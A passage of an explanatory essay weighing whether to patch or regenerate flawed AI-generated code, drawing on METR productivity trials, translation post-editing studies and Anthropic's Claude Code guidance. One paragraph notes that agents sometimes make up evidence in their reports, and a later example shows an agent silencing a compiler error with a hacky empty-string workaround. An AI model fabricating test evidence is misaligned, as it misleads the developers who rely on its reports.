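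Using an average acceptance rate underestimates the review time for regeneration. If the person accepts 90% of drafts for half the tasks and 30% for the other half, the average is still 60%, but the expected review time is 44 minutes because the person has to read so many drafts for the hard tasks.

Acceptance rates do vary this much between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but only 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). If reviewers accepted drafts at those rates and spent 20 minutes on each, they would need 43 minutes per accepted draft for the research tasks and 80 minutes for the coding tasks.

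### How tests and side effects change the answer

Now suppose automatic tests reject 90% of the versions that the reviewer would reject and pass all the others. The reviewer then accepts about 94% of the drafts they see and 91% of the patches. The table gives the expected review time in minutes.

| Situation | New drafts | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| No tests, reviewer has read the flawed draft | 33 | 8 |
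| Good tests, reviewer has read the flawed draft | 21 | 4 |
| Good tests, nobody has read the flawed draft | 21 | 20 |
| No tests, each patch affects four other places | 33 | 40 |

In the third row, the draft fails a test before anyone reads it, and the model repairs it until it passes. The reviewer then has to read the whole program, just as they would with a new draft. Reviewing time is therefore no reason to prefer either strategy, and the choice should depend on success rates and compute.

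In the last row, the reviewer checks the patch and four other places, spending 4 minutes on each. Patching loses its advantage once a single patch takes more than about 17 minutes to check. The number of changed lines can be a poor guide to checking time, because changing one line in a widely used function can affect dozens of others.

Evidence from the tests can also shorten each review. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to ask for the test output and the command that produced it, because reading these is faster than repeating the check. The output should come directly from the testing tool, since agents sometimes make up evidence in their reports.

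### What developers' time records show

The best measurements of how AI affects experienced developers' time come from METR. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

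The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations, so they went through more than two for each one they kept. Accepted code still took work, since all the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three quarters said they read every line of it.

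In the 44 AI-allowed tasks with usable screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task. A 19% slowdown means about 16% of the time on AI-allowed tasks was extra, so reviewing and cleanup probably explain only part of that extra time. Developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for the model.

Some developers tried another prompt when they rejected a generation, and others reverted the changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then removed all the generated code and wrote the solution himself. The researchers did not compare the time spent on repairs and new attempts, so the trial can't show which took less time.

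Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution correctly but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A person or model can add missing documentation without touching the working code. Regenerating the whole solution could break the part that was correct, and a reviewer would have to check all of it again.

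These models are now old, and METR's later results are more favourable to AI. Its February follow-up (METR, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

The true time savings may be larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR therefore calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

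In the follow-up, it was also hard to measure the time of people who worked on something else while an agent was running. A new attempt can run in the background and take almost none of a person's time until there is something to read, while closely supervising a repair takes their attention throughout.

People's estimates of how much time AI saves them are unreliable. Participants in METR's May survey (2026) reported working at a median of three times their previous speed, but METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these gains. The developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster, so a team choosing between patches and new drafts would do better to time several of each.

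Across companies, checking seems to be growing faster than output. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change all grew several times faster than the gains for individuals. The figures come from a vendor and don't show that AI caused the increases, but they are a good reason to include review time in any estimate of savings.

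### How often people still step in

AI generates three quarters of Google's new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, concludes that people remain involved in AI research even though AI has automated parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

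Steering in the 88% figure could mean anything from one sentence of advice to an afternoon of debugging, so the figure does not mean that people had to repair 88% of the changes. Estimating how much work each strategy requires of people would also take data on how long they spent and whether they wrote prompts, reviewed drafts or edited the code.

### What translators gain from correcting a draft

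Translators have been correcting machine output, a practice called post-editing, for much longer than programmers have. In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (2013), Spence Green, Jeffrey Heer and Christopher Manning compared post-editing with unaided translation from English into Arabic, French and German. Post-editing was faster and produced better translations.

Antonio Toral, Martijn Wieling and Andy Way later tested a more difficult kind of text in *Post-editing Effort of a Novel With Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2018). Six professional translators worked on a chapter of a fantasy novel, from English into Catalan. They were 36% more productive when they corrected a neural translation than when they translated from scratch. They paused 42% less often, but their pauses were 25% longer, which suggests that they typed less but thought longer at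 each difficult point.

People who edit a draft can also stay too close to it. In *Post-editese* (2019), Toral found that machine translations that people had edited used simpler language and kept more of the original language's patterns than translations written from scratch. Counting errors would not reveal this effect, which resembles anchoring in models.

These studies support human patching when the draft is good and most corrections are local. A translator can compare each sentence with the original, and correcting one sentence rarely creates an error elsewhere in the text. In software, a fix is more likely to break something elsewhere. The studies compare correcting a machine draft with human translation from scratch, so they don't show whether generating a second machine translation would have saved more time.

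### The case for deleting the code

*Happy to Delete*, part of a collection of advice on programming with AI, argues that people are too attached to generated code. They treat it as if someone had spent hours writing it and keep fixing a version they should discard. It recommends that people save the project before each AI change, revert when an attempt goes wrong, and put what they learned into the next prompt. If the second or third round brings no improvement, it recommends deleting the code and starting again.

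Generating code takes little time, but people still have to read it. In the example above, a new draft takes 20 minutes to review even if the model wrote it in ten seconds. Deleting a draft makes the most sense when the reviewer can see within a minute that it is bad, or when the whole approach is wrong and a repair would change most of the code anyway.

*Happy to Delete* suggests a prompt that describes the problem and a better approach, then tells the model to run `git reset --hard`, which restores the files to their last saved version. Without this instruction, the model often tries to rewrite the original code from memory. But the command leaves the failed attempt in the conversation, which lowered success in the AgentRewind experiment, so restoring the files and then making the improved request in a new conversation is safer. The person should save their own work first, because the command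 also discards their unsaved changes to the project's existing files.

### When to start a clean session

Anthropic advises users to clear the conversation and write a better first prompt after two failed corrections of the same problem. Its guide says a clean session with a better prompt "almost always" does better than a long one full of corrections, but gives no data.

A person can decide when to stop correcting an output and start a clean session by comparing the chance of success per minute of work. Suppose each correction takes 4 minutes to describe and 4 to check, and its chance of success starts at 50% and halves after each failure. A clean session takes 5 minutes to prompt and 20 to review, and succeeds 60% of the time. The chance of success per minute is then 6.3% for the first correction, 3.1% for the second and 1.6% for the third, compared with 2.4% for the clean session, so the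 person would do better to switch after two failures. If the new draft took 40 minutes to review, they would do better to try a third correction first.

Experiments support starting a clean session, but not the claim that it "almost always" works better. Laban and colleagues got better results from a new conversation than from restating the requirements in the old one, but Li and colleagues found that removing earlier replies made results worse on programming tasks.

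Clearing the conversation also leaves the half-corrected files in place, and models in the *SWE-Residual* experiment did badly when they inherited faulty work without being warned. A person who clears the conversation should also restore the files or tell the model which parts are unverified.

### Keep the specification and regenerate the code

Some programmers would keep the specification, a written description of what the program must do, and treat the code as disposable. For larger features, Anthropic suggests having Claude interview the user, write a specification and then implement it in a new session. The specification should list the files and interfaces involved and what is outside the task, and end with a check that the whole feature works.

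*Radical Ideas for Code Review Volume* discusses a more extreme version, in which a team regenerates and tests code instead of reviewing it. The idea came from ChatGPT, and the post says such a product is unlikely to survive long enough to have users. One reader objected that regenerating a complex system might take "a trillion tokens and multiple days". Another thought the approach might work for parts of a codebase.

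Writing a good specification takes time, but the team can use it repeatedly. Suppose the specification and its tests take an hour to write and reduce the human time for each new version from 33 minutes to 10. By the third version, the team has saved more than the hour it spent. If it regenerates the code only once, it loses 37 minutes.

This calculation assumes that the specification and tests contain everything that matters. The CodeThread results suggest that they may not for established projects, even when the new code passes every test. The developers in METR's first trial described the same problem. One said that models didn't know a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, and that this kind of knowledge was hard to put in a prompt.

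Regenerating from a specification is therefore most promising for a small component with a clear interface and good tests. For an old program with undocumented behaviour, someone would first have to find that behaviour and write it down, which could take more time than all the small repairs the program would need over several years.

### The case for an informed patch

The argument for patching is that someone who has read the code may see a simpler fix than the model does. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) gives an example from CCMenu, a Mac app that shows the status of software builds. Doernenburg asked an agent to add support for GitLab. The app can send GitLab an access token, a string that identifies the user, but it doesn't need one to get public information.

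The agent wrote functions that required a token. When another part of the program called one of these functions without a token, the compiler reported an error, and Doernenburg pasted the message back to the agent. The agent then changed the code to send an empty string whenever there was no token.

The program then compiled and mostly worked, but an empty string now meant "no token", although the app already had a proper way to represent a missing token. Every call to these functions would have needed the same change. The right fix was to add one question mark to the function's definition, which tells the compiler that the token is optional.

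A loop that stopped when the code compiled would have accepted the agent's fix. Doernenburg rejected it because he knew what the optional token was for. He calls the case an anecdote. He used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for this part, and later found that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 needed less rework.

A person who knows the right fix can still have the model make it. Doernenburg could have told the agent to make the token optional, or put that requirement in a new prompt. Olausson and colleagues found that models' repairs succeed more often when a person explains the fault. But when the fix is a single character, typing it takes less time than describing it and checking what the model changed.

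### What people learn, and what they lose

After a small patch, most of what people knew about the code is still true. Regeneration can make that knowledge out of date, even if the new version does the same thing. The next reviewer has to read the code again, so the 20 minutes in the example can recur each time someone replaces the draft.

There is little direct evidence on how much reviewers understand or remember under each strategy. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on kinds of tasks they knew well. This fits the idea that their existing knowledge was valuable, but doesn't show that patching preserved it. One developer said he "didn't really think about some of the problems" when using AI, which could happen with either strategy.

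Reviewers who already know the code can also miss a fault, because they may read what they expect to find. A team can reduce this risk without replacing the code by asking a colleague or a new model session to review the patch. Anthropic recommends giving the new session only the changes and the criteria for judging them. A person still has to check whether the reported problems are real.

The strategies also differ in how well they record the reason for a change. A patch that adds one condition, with a note about the bug it fixes, is easy to understand a year later. If regenerating the code changes 300 lines to fix the same bug, the important line is hard to find. A specification can record the reason if someone updates it before regenerating the code. Reverting usually leaves no record of the failed attempt, so another person may try the same approach unless someone notes why it failed.

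Recurring mistakes are easy to overlook when people fix each one by hand. Doernenburg's agent repeatedly rewrote code for building web addresses instead of using CCMenu's existing functions, and it often left out an option needed for testing. Someone could fix each case in a few minutes, but the correction wouldn't carry over to the next session.

Claude Code users can record such lessons in a CLAUDE.md file, which the model receives at the start of every session. Anthropic advises keeping this file short, because the model overlooks important rules in a long one. Some rules also become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

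If software can check a lesson, a test is a better place for it than CLAUDE.md, because the test doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. For CCMenu, a test could confirm that every web address still changes when someone sets the testing option. It would work equally well on a patch and on a version written from scratch.
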